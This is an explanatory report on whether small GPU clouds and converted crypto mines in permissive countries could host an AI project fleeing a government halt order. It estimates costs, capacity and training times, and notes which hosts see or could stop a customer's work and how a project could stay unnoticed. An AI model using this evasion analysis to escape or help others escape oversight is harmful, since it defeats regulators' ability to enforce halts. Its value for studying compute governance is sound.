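# Could Former Crypto Miners and Small GPU Clouds Host an AI Project Fleeing a Halt Order?

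## What are neoclouds and converted crypto miners, and why might a halted AI project turn to them?

Neoclouds are cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which the industry calls hyperscalers because of their size, also rent out GPUs, alongside hundreds of other services. Converted miners are companies that built their sites to mine cryptocurrency and now use some of them for AI computing. The two groups overlap, since several neoclouds began as miners. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU clouds, dates the name "neocloud" to October 2024 and counts 209 providers of rented GPUs worldwide, including hyperscalers.

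Most customers choose between a neocloud and a hyperscaler based on price, quality and availability. A developer whose government had ordered it to stop work would have another reason to consider smaller firms, because some of them operate outside that government's direct reach.

### What it means to rent a cluster

One GPU can run a small model, but training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working on a single calculation. They have to exchange results at every step before they can continue, so the network between them matters almost as much as the chips, and one faulty machine can hold up all the others. A cluster is a set of GPUs connected by a network fast enough for this work.

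The customer normally doesn't see the machines. It logs in over the internet, copies its data to shared storage and submits jobs to a scheduler, a program that assigns work to free machines. Providers charge by the GPU-hour. Nanos and colleagues compare contracts lasting from one month to three years.

Providers vary widely in quality. Nanos and colleagues rated 84 and recommended 37. Some of the firms they tested first installed Slurm, a standard scheduler, about a week before handing over a test cluster. In simple tests, such as timing the installation of a common AI software package, one provider was more than ten times slower than the best. They judged that a provider that fails such tests will almost certainly fail at a training job that runs for weeks across many machines. The figure of 209 providers therefore overstates the choice open to a project that wants to keep training large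 models, though a project that only wants to run a model it already has could use a less capable host.

### Where the firms came from

Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on high-performance computing, describes a typical path. During the bitcoin rush, mining companies bought or built data centers that could deliver a lot of electricity to a small floor area. Then the price of bitcoin collapsed. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold these companies GPUs in bulk at low prices, and they put the chips into standard servers, added open-source cloud software and sold access. Lockwood's cynical reading is that Nvidia got hardware off its books this way and left others with the burden of running it. That is opinion, but the path fits CoreWeave in New Jersey and Applied Digital in Texas.

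Other firms entered the business in different ways. Nebius is a spin-off of Yandex, the Russian internet company. Lambda used to sell GPU workstations, and Vultr rented out ordinary virtual servers before it added GPUs.

The miners' most valuable asset turned out to be their electricity supply. *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* (Bajarin, 2026) reports that a company starting from nothing waits about a year for switchgear, more than two years for transformers, and often three to five years for a high-voltage substation. A company with a working grid connection has already done that waiting. This would matter more to a project fleeing a halt order than to ordinary customers, who can sign a contract now for a site that opens in 2028.

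### Three business models

Bajarin argues that these companies, which analysts often treat as one industry, are in three businesses that differ in how much of the equipment the company owns and operates. Those differences largely determine who could stop a customer's work and who could see it. There is no record of any of these firms handling a customer fleeing a halt order, so what follows on those two points is inferred from who controls access to what.

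CoreWeave and Nebius offer a full cloud service. They own the GPUs and supply the software that runs them, including the layer that assigns jobs to machines. CoreWeave is much better documented than Nebius. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that its revenue reached $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that customers had signed contracts for a further $132.5 billion by the end of September. CoreWeave has more than 1.7 gigawatts of power running and more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Nebius has a deal with Meta worth up to $27 billion.

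A company in this position can cut off a customer remotely by closing its account, so that the scheduler stops assigning it machines. It can also monitor how the customer uses those machines. The monitoring that Nanos and colleagues look for in a good provider covers how busy each GPU is, roughly how many calculations it performs, how much power each machine draws, how much data crosses the network, and which jobs ran for how long. Customers want these figures to find faults, but the provider that runs the monitoring system can read them too. The provider could probably use them to distinguish a long training run on thousands of GPUs from a chatbot answering the public, but not to learn what the model was for or who was behind the company that signed the contract.

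IREN, an Australian company, owns both its data centers and the GPUs in them. Bajarin classes it as a "bare-metal" cloud, meaning the customer gets whole servers and supplies most of the software. Its revenue has shifted very quickly from mining to AI. In the year to June 2026, it earned $578.2 million from mining bitcoin and $128.8 million from AI, according to The Energy Mag. Over the next three months, mining brought in $28 million and AI $200 million, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026) reports $20.3 billion in contracts for future work.

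A bare-metal provider can stop a customer just as surely, by cutting the network connection or the power to servers it owns, but it sees less of the work while it runs. When the customer controls the operating system, the provider can still measure electricity, heat and traffic volume, but it has no list of jobs unless the customer shares one. It is unclear how far this still describes IREN. The company has completed its purchase of Mirantis, a software and services firm, according to Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). IREN expects Mirantis to strengthen how its computing is "deployed, managed and operated for customers", and a host learns more about a customer's operations as it manages more of them.

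Core Scientific is a landlord. It owns land, buildings, power and cooling, and its tenants bring their own machines, an arrangement called colocation. Bajarin estimates that it earns about $1.4 million a year per megawatt, against $10 million to $12 million for CoreWeave, but the tenant bears the risk that the chips will go out of date. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* that the company now gets about 92% of its revenue from colocation, up from 18% a year earlier, and expects to leave bitcoin mining altogether by the end of 2026. CoreWeave rents all 485 megawatts for which Core Scientific currently bills. The chipmaker AMD is due to follow in 2027 with leases for 530 megawatts.

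A landlord has no login to its tenant's machines. It could cut the electricity or cooling, or lock the doors, but would risk a lawsuit unless the lease or a court order allowed it. It knows how much power the tenant draws and who comes into the building, but can learn little else about the work. Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports that a little over 185 megawatts supported more than 65,000 customer GPUs, or roughly 350 per megawatt.

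Neoclouds often rent space from converted crypto miners. A developer that rents from CoreWeave may have its jobs running in a building that belongs to Core Scientific. Either company could stop the work, though the landlord might never have heard of the developer. A fleeing project could limit how many outsiders see its work by owning its chips and dealing only with a landlord. But it would then have to get the chips or move them across borders, which may be its hardest task. Landlords also like long commitments from rich tenants. CoreWeave's contract with Core Scientific is worth $10.2 billion over twelve years, which a project on the run could hardly offer.

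The four companies are examples of business models, not the most likely hosts. CoreWeave and Core Scientific are American, so an American halt order would reach them about as easily as it would reach Microsoft. According to Morningstar's *IREN Ltd*, IREN's data centers were in Canada and the United States, but the company has since expanded into Europe by buying another firm, Nostrum. CoreWeave has more than 1.3 gigawatts under contract outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain, but Global Data Center Hub notes that it has not disclosed how much of this is operating. A smaller company with one of these business models, incorporated and operating elsewhere, would be a more likely private host.

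### A project under a halt order

Suppose a state orders an AI project to stop. The project might be a whole company or one team within it, and the order might rest on a new statute, an emergency power or a treaty. The project's home state tells the large clouds subject to its law to cut the project off, and they comply. Some of the people involved decide to carry on abroad. There was a warning in 2024 that developers and computing providers might relocate to escape regulation, though others argue that the leading American companies could not leave the United States even if they wanted to.

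To start again, the project would need its model weights. These are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them or more, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, fairly standard software and enough chips can run the model. A project that lost its weights would have to pay for the training again.

Weights are also the easiest thing to move. Nanos and colleagues found that GPU clouds took a median of about 35 seconds to download a model with 15 billion weights. A model a hundred times as large would take about an hour at the same speed. If someone took a copy abroad before the order took effect, or kept one in defiance of it, the home state could do little to recover it.

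A halted AI project can rent computing capacity faster than it can move its staff or money. Staff have to emigrate or work remotely, and those who stay behind remain subject to the home state's courts. Money has to get from the project's backers to the host, usually through banks that governments also regulate. Chips and power are the hardest to arrange from scratch at short notice, so a company that already has both in one building and rents them by the month looks like an obvious choice.

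A host that can fill its machines with lawful customers has little reason to take on a legally dangerous one, unless it pays far more than they do. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive described its near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Fortune, 2026). CoreWeave's prices rose by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. Some of these firms also depend heavily on one customer. Microsoft accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Core Scientific warns investors that its colocation business relies heavily on a single customer. Such a firm could lose most of its income if its main customer objected to its hosting the halted project.

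Still, neoclouds find upfront payment attractive because they have to pay for chips long before the chips earn anything. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers over three months. A fleeing project that could pay a year's rent in advance might interest a smaller company with idle machines and no major customer like Microsoft to lose. However, such a company may not have enough machines.

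Much would also depend on the government of the country where the machines are located. If that government sponsored the project by inviting it in, finding it electricity and refusing foreign demands to hand it over, the choice of hosting company would matter little.

A second government might merely tolerate the project. Officials know roughly what is going on, no local law forbids it, and they see no reason to act. But they have promised nothing and could change their minds after a single request from a more powerful government.

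Or the government might not have noticed, since a data center looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing. At Core Scientific's ratio, 10,000 GPUs would draw nearly 30 megawatts. The local utility would know about a load of that size but would have no particular reason to ask which model the chips were training. A project that relies on going unnoticed has to hide its identity from anyone who might tell the authorities, possibly including its host.

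The question of a private host arises when a country's government tolerates the project or doesn't know about it. In either case, the company has no promise of protection to pass on to its customer. No halted AI project is known to have fled to such a host. The closest evidence comes from how permissive countries, which neither forbid such work nor have agreed to protect it, have treated crypto miners and outlaw web hosts. There is also evidence from Megaspeed, a GPU cloud that the United States blacklisted in November 2026.

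## What does it take to turn a crypto mine into an AI data center?

A company that converts a crypto mine for AI keeps the electricity supply and replaces most of the rest, beginning with the mining machines.

A bitcoin-mining chip performs a single calculation. It combines a block of transaction data with a trial number, scrambles the result with a fixed function called SHA-256, and checks whether the output is low enough to win a reward. If it isn't, the chip tries another number. The function is built into the chip's wiring, so software can't make the chip do a different calculation. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A mining chip has no circuits for that and almost no memory to hold a model, so an AI project would have no use for it.

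By contrast, people mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, on ordinary graphics cards until September 2022. These cards are GPUs and can run AI software. CoreWeave started as an Ethereum miner, according to The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave*. But the cards have too little memory to train large models. Nvidia's RTX 3090, one of the best, has 24 gigabytes. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 gigabytes, the memory of 47 such cards.

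Those 47 cards would have to exchange results at every step. Mining rigs typically connected each card through a single data lane carrying about one gigabyte a second, compared with several hundred between GPUs in a data-center server, so the cards would spend most of their time waiting. Nanos and colleagues don't recommend providers that offer nothing newer than cards like the RTX 3090. They expect at least the H100, a data-center GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. A fleeing project could run a small, already trained model on old mining cards but could not realistically train a large one.

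### What a converter can keep

A converted mine can keep its grid connection, which is its most valuable asset, along with its utility contract, substation and large transformers, if they are big enough. When converting its mine in Denton, Texas, Core Scientific raised the site's power supply from 297 to 394 megawatts and its leased land from 31 to 78 acres, according to TheEnergyMag's *Core Converts Denton Bitcoin Mine to HPC, Secures Expansion Capacity* (2024). The Real Deal's *Core Scientific to Convert Bitcoin Mining Site to Data Center* (2024) reported that transmission upgrades would follow between 2027 and 2029.

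Only part of a site's grid power reaches the computers. Galaxy, a digital-assets company that converted the Helios mine in West Texas, reports that about 200 megawatts from the grid provides 133 megawatts for its tenant's machines. Cooling uses part of the difference, and operators keep some in reserve for hot days and equipment failures.

A typical mine is a long metal shed in which fans pull outside air past shelves of machines, each drawing a few kilowatts. AI racks use much more power in the same space. Bitfarms, a mining company since renamed Keel Infrastructure, designed its conversion at Moses Lake, in Washington state, for up to 190 kilowatts per rack. At that power, a rack the size of a wardrobe gives off more heat than a hundred household heaters, and moving air can't remove it fast enough. Pipes have to carry liquid to the chips and back out to be cooled.

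A crypto mine's building may not be worth keeping. Mining buildings and AI data centers are generally not interchangeable because their cooling, networking, power distribution and backup all differ, according to Data Center Frontier's *Moses Lake Moves From Bitcoin to AI and HPC*. Keel demolished the mining building at Moses Lake. Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner with large sites in Texas, has reused some of its buildings, but its new standard design supplies 168 megawatts per building at more than 1,000 watts per square foot, according to TheEnergyMag's *Riot Expands AMD Deal to 50 MW* (2026).

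Even when the building is sound, fitting out the interior is expensive. *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), an entry in a directory that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and company documents, lists a $110 million fit-out of one existing hall at Denton, scheduled from September 2026 to May 2027. Epoch AI expects the hall to add 20 megawatts, so the interior alone would take about nine months and cost $5.5 million per megawatt.

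Mines rarely have backup generators. Satellite images of Helios from August 2025 show concrete pads for generators under construction, according to Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* (2026). Stockwatch's *Keel Infra strikes backup power deal for Moses Lake* (2026) reports that Keel signed a separate contract for backup power at Moses Lake in September 2026.

Whoever converts the mine also has to build the internal network from scratch. Mining machines send and receive short messages over ordinary cables, but a training cluster needs a high-speed network such as Nvidia's InfiniBand. Nanos and colleagues found that many neoclouds don't know InfiniBand well. On several test clusters that were supposed to be isolated, the researchers could see other machines on the provider's network. A fleeing project that rented from such a provider might be visible to other customers.

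A fast internet connection matters less for training than for serving users. Mines need little bandwidth, and Keel was only beginning to sign its final fiber contracts in the second quarter of 2026, according to Keel Infrastructure (2026). But at 3.4 gigabits a second, the median in Nanos and colleagues' download test, downloading a hundred terabytes of training data would take less than three days. A project that only trained models could therefore manage with a fairly ordinary connection, while one that served millions of users would need a faster link and a backup.

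### Power cuts and checkpoints

A mine that loses power gives up only the income from the hours it is off, because each attempt at the bitcoin puzzle is independent of the last. That makes mines easy for a utility to disconnect, and some governments short of electricity have cut them off.

Each step of a training run builds on earlier ones, and a power cut erases whatever the GPUs hold in memory. To limit the loss, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume, and restart from the latest one. They would need checkpoints even if the power never failed, because parts break. In Nvidia's recent systems, one faulty component can force the operator to take a whole rack of 72 GPUs out of service, according to Nanos and colleagues.

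Suppose each save pauses the run for *s* minutes, the project saves every *T* minutes, and the power fails every *M* minutes on average. Saving takes *s*/*T* of the project's time. Each outage destroys an average of *T*/2 minutes of work, which adds a loss of *T*/(2*M*). The total loss is smallest when *T* = √(2*sM*). With one-minute saves and one outage a day, the best interval is about 54 minutes, and the project loses just under 4% of its time. Half-hour restarts would add another 2%.

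Even with checkpoints, four hours a day without electricity would take away another 17% of the project's computing time. A project that only trained models might accept that loss and skip the generators, which would make the conversion cheaper, but one with paying users around the clock would need them.

### Finished and delayed conversions

Helios is the best-documented finished conversion. Galaxy bought the site, then a 180-megawatt bitcoin mine, in December 2022. CoreWeave leased 133 megawatts in March 2025, and work was under way by late April, according to TheEnergyMag's *Galaxy Expands CoreWeave Deal, Accelerates Shift From Bitcoin Mining to AI Hosting* (2025). Galaxy finished this first phase on schedule and on budget, and CoreWeave's rent began in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimated that finishing the remaining work and installing chips would take about two more months,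 with full operation at the end of August 2026, about 16 months after work started.

The law firm Milbank (2025), which advised Galaxy on the financing, describes a $1.4 billion loan covering 80% of the cost and $350 million from Galaxy. The total of $1.75 billion is about $13 million for each megawatt available to computers, not including the chips, which belong to CoreWeave. Galaxy describes the second phase of Helios, due to start arriving in the first half of 2027, as "greenfield", meaning new construction on empty land. So Galaxy got the site and the grid connection from the old mine, but most of the growth at Helios will come from new buildings.

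Denton is larger and took longer. By Epoch AI's timeline, construction began in November 2024, the first 8 megawatts started running at the end of May 2025, and all seven buildings, with 262 megawatts, were running by July 2026. Contractors lost about 60 days because rain and wind kept them from pouring concrete, and completion slipped by several months, according to TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Blockspace's *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* mentions an alleged transformer fire as another possible cause. Core Scientific put the cost of the conversion at $6.1 billion, according to Connect CRE's *Core Switching Out Denton Bitcoin Mining Site*. That is about $23 million per megawatt, so far above the figure for Helios that it probably includes some of the tenant's machines.

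Riot's conversion at Rockdale, Texas, was much cheaper and quicker. TheEnergyMag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported in January that Riot would refit existing buildings to supply 25 megawatts to AMD by May, for $89.8 million, or $3.6 million per megawatt. Riot finished on time and on budget, according to Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases*. In MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Riot says it expects the next 25 megawatts to cost $3.3 million per megawatt because the first phase already prepared the building.

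Those prices may not hold for a whole site. Loadline's *Riot Rockdale* (2026), an unsigned research note, points out that Rockdale has seven buildings with two different cooling systems, and that it is unclear how much of the fitting-out AMD is paying for. It contrasts Riot's figure with the $9 million to $11 million per megawatt that Cipher, another former miner, disclosed for a 168-megawatt project. Riot's schedule also suggests that bigger blocks take longer. Riot plans to deliver the first half of a further 191 megawatts at Rockdale in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028.

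The conversion at Moses Lake is behind schedule. Bitfarms planned to finish converting this 18-megawatt mine in December 2026, with $128 million of equipment and building materials from a single supplier. In May 2026, the company, since renamed Keel, signed another contract for the site, worth $32.6 million, according to TheEnergyMag's *KEEL Spent $52M on HPC Expansion* (2026). Together, the two contracts come to about $9 million per megawatt of grid power. Mining stopped only in April 2026, and a state construction record gives an end date of December 2027. Keel now expects to switch the site on in 2027 and has no tenant for it, according to Kearing's *Bitfarms Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

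A fleeing project might have trouble leasing even an empty building. Keel is paying for Moses Lake without waiting for a lease, and its management thinks the site would suit a smaller AI or cloud company. But Keel, like Core Scientific, wants long commitments, and its chief executive describes a lease as "a 15-year commitment". For its larger sites, Keel is also looking for tenants that have investment-grade credit or a guarantor with it.

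### A 100-megawatt example

Suppose a company in a permissive country has a mine with a 100-megawatt grid connection and refits all of it for current GPUs. If the same share of power reaches the computers as at Helios, they would get about 67 megawatts, enough for at least 350 racks at 190 kilowatts each. The costs below are based on figures from the American sites, applied to those 67 megawatts.

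| Item | Cost per megawatt for computers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Light refit of existing buildings, at Riot's first-phase cost | $3.6 million | $240 million |
| Full conversion, from Cipher's low estimate to the cost at Helios | $9 million to $13 million | $600 million to $880 million |
| Chips, servers and network | $25 million to $38 million | $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion |

The company would pay for one of the first two rows, plus the third, the machines, whose cost is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Helios at $5.0 billion for 132 megawatts, without separating the building from the machines. If that includes the $1.75 billion building, the machines cost about $25 million per megawatt. If it doesn't, they cost about $38 million. Either way, they cost at least roughly twice as much as a full conversion. That money would buy the company about as much computing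 power as 81,000 H100s.

Spread over five years, the price of the chips comes to between $39,000 and $57,000 an hour whether or not they are running, so four hours a day without electricity would waste at least $155,000 a day. That makes generators look like a reasonable purchase, even for a project that only trains models.

At the pace of Helios, the work would take about 16 months, but it could easily take longer. Keel has 110 megawatts of secured power at Sharon, Pennsylvania, but is still waiting for a state environmental permit and expects no revenue from its Pennsylvania sites until early 2028. A permissive country might issue permits faster, but it could do little to shorten the wait for cooling equipment and switchgear, and it might have fewer contractors with experience in this work.

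A project fleeing a halt order could hardly wait that long. It would need an already converted site or a partial refit like Riot's first phase. Riot delivered those 25 megawatts between January and May 2026, but the first 5 megawatts were ready in January, so it must have started preparing earlier.

### Conversions outside North America and Europe

All four conversions are in the United States, where listed companies must publish their spending and satellite analysts watch the sites closely. It is unclear whether any mine outside North America and Europe has become a large AI data center. A private company could convert one without publishing dates or costs.

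The bitcoin miner Bitdeer has $800 million in customer commitments for an AI data center in Malaysia, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026). These commitments show that a mining company can find AI customers in Southeast Asia, but they aren't evidence of a conversion, because a miner can build a new data center without reusing a mine.

Keel, by contrast, sold its Latin American mines and now develops AI sites only in the United States and Canada, as Keel Infrastructure (2026) told investors in May. But a mine keeps its grid connection when it is sold, so a new owner with enough money could still convert it.

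## How much computing power do these firms hold in permissive countries, and how much would a fleeing project need?

The two largest AI data centers known to be running outside the United States are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne, a landlord, operates both. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts the larger one at 584,000 H100-equivalents, about seven times what the converted 100-megawatt mine in the earlier example could hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines an H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100.

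Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips at Nusajaya. Its estimate may also be too high. Four buildings that account for almost half of the site's power still showed some construction work in April 2026, and Epoch AI assumes they reached full capacity by October.

The table lists the main sites and projects with a known operator. Its other figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia*, and two sources that republish Epoch AI's data, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* and Globaia (2026).

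| Site | Operator | Running | Announced or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne | 473 megawatts | |
| Kempas, Malaysia | DayOne | 422 megawatts | |
| Two sites in Malaysia | Firmus | None reported | Nvidia Vera Rubin systems for OpenAI |
| Melbourne, Australia | Firmus | 41 megawatts, 18,400 B300 GPUs | |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (likely owner of the chips) | None by mid-November 2026 | 1,000 megawatts by early 2028 |

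None of these countries is known to have said how it would treat a fleeing AI project, so we can only guess which would be permissive. Australia seems the least likely because it is a close American ally.

Firmus is the only neocloud in the table. Converge Digest's *NeoClouds* (2025) ranks 13 neoclouds by estimated number of GPUs, and almost all their sites are in North America and Europe. The three with sites spread more widely, Vultr, RunPod and Together AI, are American and had about 32,000 GPUs between them worldwide. The evidence for CoreWeave's capacity in India and Indonesia and for Bitdeer's project in Malaysia comes mainly from contracts. Former crypto miners and small GPU clouds therefore account for little of the known capacity in these regions, although some may rent space from landlords like DayOne.

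### Announced capacity and empty space

Malaysia has planned several times as much data center capacity as it has built. NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* cites the property firm JLL's estimates that data centers of all kinds had 1,025 megawatts running at the end of 2025 and would have about 2,100 a year later. Another 4,000 megawatts were planned. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports a pipeline of 8,542 megawatts in Johor alone, but only 0.7% of existing colocation space there was vacant.

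At that rate, 900 megawatts of colocation space would have about 6 megawatts empty, enough for some 4,500 H100s if one tenant could get all of it. A fleeing project would find very little space in Johor today, even if announcements suggest there will be more by 2028.

The Gulf will have even more computing power if its planned data centers are built. Epoch AI projects about 2 million H100-equivalents for Stargate UAE, but still listed the whole site as under construction on November 18, 2026. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that the first fifth was on schedule to open in 2026. The National (2025) reported that Khazna, the G42 company building the site, already had nearly 450 megawatts in May 2025, but that figure includes non-AI data centers. G42's chairman is also the country's national security adviser, so a project that rented from G42 would in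 effect be asking the government for shelter.

Evidence for Latin America, Africa and Central Asia is old and incomplete. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed every location where six of the largest American and Chinese clouds offered GPUs in October 2023. They found six in Latin America, none in Central Asia, and one in Africa, which was in South Africa. None of the seven offered a GPU newer than the V100, which dates from 2017. The census didn't count chips and left out smaller clouds, so it doesn't rule out a private cluster in Paraguay or Kazakhstan.

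Even the best current data would probably miss a small host. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the sites Epoch AI tracked in July 2026 held about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. That leaves about 32 million at untracked sites. A cluster of 13,000 H100s would be 0.04% of that.

### Capacity that Chinese tenants might leave

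Some of the occupied space in Southeast Asia could become available. Chinese companies rent a lot of it, and a US rule of November 2026 requires a license before almost any AI data center can serve them.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, gives a base-case estimate that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. No public data shows who uses each building, so the base case relies on known owners and tenants. Her upper bound, 63% of total capacity, assumes every unknown tenant is Chinese.

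If the two percentages refer to roughly the same buildings, unidentified tenants occupy about 31% of the region's capacity. A project that wanted to hide its name from outsiders would be one of many tenants researchers can't identify, though its landlord might still know who it was.

By JLL's figure for the end of 2025, 45% of Malaysia's capacity is about 460 megawatts. An 18-megawatt site would be 4% of that, so a fleeing project would need only a small part of what Chinese companies might give up. But several things could prevent the project from getting even that part.

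A data center can count as China-linked because of its owner, even if its tenants are not Chinese and have no reason to leave. Bridge and DayOne, which Garcia Herrero ties to China mainly through their tenant ByteDance, hold 35% of the capacity held by the region's ten largest operators. Chinese tenants might also get licenses, or the United States might relax the rule in trade talks. 84% of the region's data centers are colocation sites, where a departing tenant may take its GPUs.

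Other customers would compete for the space too. Garcia Herrero leaves open whether the American hyperscalers will take it, and OpenAI is already contracting for capacity in Malaysia. A fleeing project would probably have its best chance with a smaller operator that had lost its main tenant, still had loans to repay and hadn't attracted one of these large buyers.

### How long one training run would take

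The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, December 2026, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

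backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. He uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5, which is a guess.

The length of a run is its number of operations divided by the speed of the cluster. That speed is the number of GPUs, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak they reach in practice. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and network, so a site with 18 megawatts for its computers, the size of a lease in the Megaspeed case, would hold about 12,900 of them. This ratio is close to that of a site in Atlanta where Elon Musk's AI company runs 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s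 on 17.3 megawatts, according to Globaia.

Each H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the cluster reaches 40% of that peak, its 12,900 GPUs perform about 5.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and take about 225 days to complete 10²⁶ operations.

Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. At Dalton, Georgia, where Core Scientific rebuilt a site for CoreWeave, Globaia lists 12,750 of Nvidia's B300s on 28 megawatts, or 2.2 kilowatts each. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The 18-megawatt site would hold only about 8,200 B300s, but they would finish the same run in about 140 days.

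The next table applies the same 40% to larger sites and to runs of different sizes. The smallest run uses 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Anthropic now wants regulation of large developers' models to start, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

| Site | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 3 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 megawatts of H100s | 22 days | 225 days | 675 days |
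| 18 megawatts of B300s | 14 days | 140 days | 420 days |
| Firmus's Melbourne site (B300s) | 6 days | 62 days | 187 days |
| Converted 100-megawatt mine | 4 days | 36 days | 107 days |

Nusajaya could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 5 days if one customer could rent all of it and link its buildings into one cluster.

These times depend heavily on the 40% figure. A host with a badly built network might reach 30%, and then the H100 site would need 300 days. The calculation also uses the chips' speed for 16-bit numbers. The chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a team that could train reliably at the lower precision might need little more than half the time.

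A single modest site could train a model about the size of most Claude models of 2026, but the project would have to stay there undisturbed for four to eight months. At a site the size of the converted mine, training would take about five weeks.

### Computing beyond the final run

Those figures cover one successful run by a team that already knows what to do. Before that run, developers train many small models to test data and methods, because a bad choice in the big run wastes far more computing. Some large runs also fail or produce a disappointing model. If experiments and failures used as much computing as the final run, the 18-megawatt H100 site would be busy for 450 days.

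At $3 an hour for each H100, a plausible rental price, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $210 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, almost fifty times as much. A large part of that must go to serving paying customers. A fleeing project could do without most of those customers, so it wouldn't need anything like Anthropic's budget, but it couldn't continue Anthropic's research program on 18 megawatts.

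Running a finished model takes less computing power than training one, unless the project has many users. Generating one token, a word or a piece of one, takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion weights per token. Generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training does. If they reach only 10% of their peak speed, a thousand copies of such a model, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need about 450 H100s, less than 4% of the 18-megawatt site's capacity. Serving a million people at once, with one copy each, would take 450,000 H100s.

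This favors a project that wants to use its model as a workforce. The project could run a thousand AI programmers and researchers on the model it brought and leave most of the site free for the experiments they design, whereas a consumer chatbot company would soon run out of machines.

### Gains in efficiency

The computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls quickly as developers find better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it falls about sixfold a year. They used many tests to place models on a single scale of ability, then estimated how much less computing later models needed to reach the same score. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year.

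At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 225 days on the H100 site today would take about 38 days there a year from now, and about 23 days on the B300 site. At the threefold rate, the times would be 75 and 47 days. A project that could wait would therefore need a much smaller host, or a much shorter stay with the same one.

Progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. Radar Digital reports that, by the evaluator METR's calculation, OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the previous three years. Scores on tests of ability have not improved correspondingly faster, so it is uncertain how much a fleeing project would gain.

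The project would also need the better methods. It could find some itself, but the experiments would take more computing power. It could copy what others publish, but the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. A halt order might make the methods easier to get. backslashN describes a proposed arrangement called Plan A, under which developers would publicly share improvements in training while governments monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may already be large enough to exploit these improvements, or soon will be.

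Nesov is less alarmed. He estimates that the newest methods cut the computing needed by a factor of three. If his guess about Fable 5 is right, matching that model would still take about 10²⁶ operations, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. Which of them is right depends on how capable a model has to be before a halt order needs to stop it. Matching last year's abilities is much easier than keeping up with companies that are still allowed to work.

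### Joining several small sites

If no single host has enough machines, a project could try to spread one training run over several hosts. Ordinary training won't work this way, because all the GPUs exchange results at every step. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange is about 2 terabytes. Nanos and colleagues measured a median download speed of 3.4 gigabits a second at GPU clouds. At that speed, sending 2 terabytes would take 78 minutes, while a training step takes seconds.

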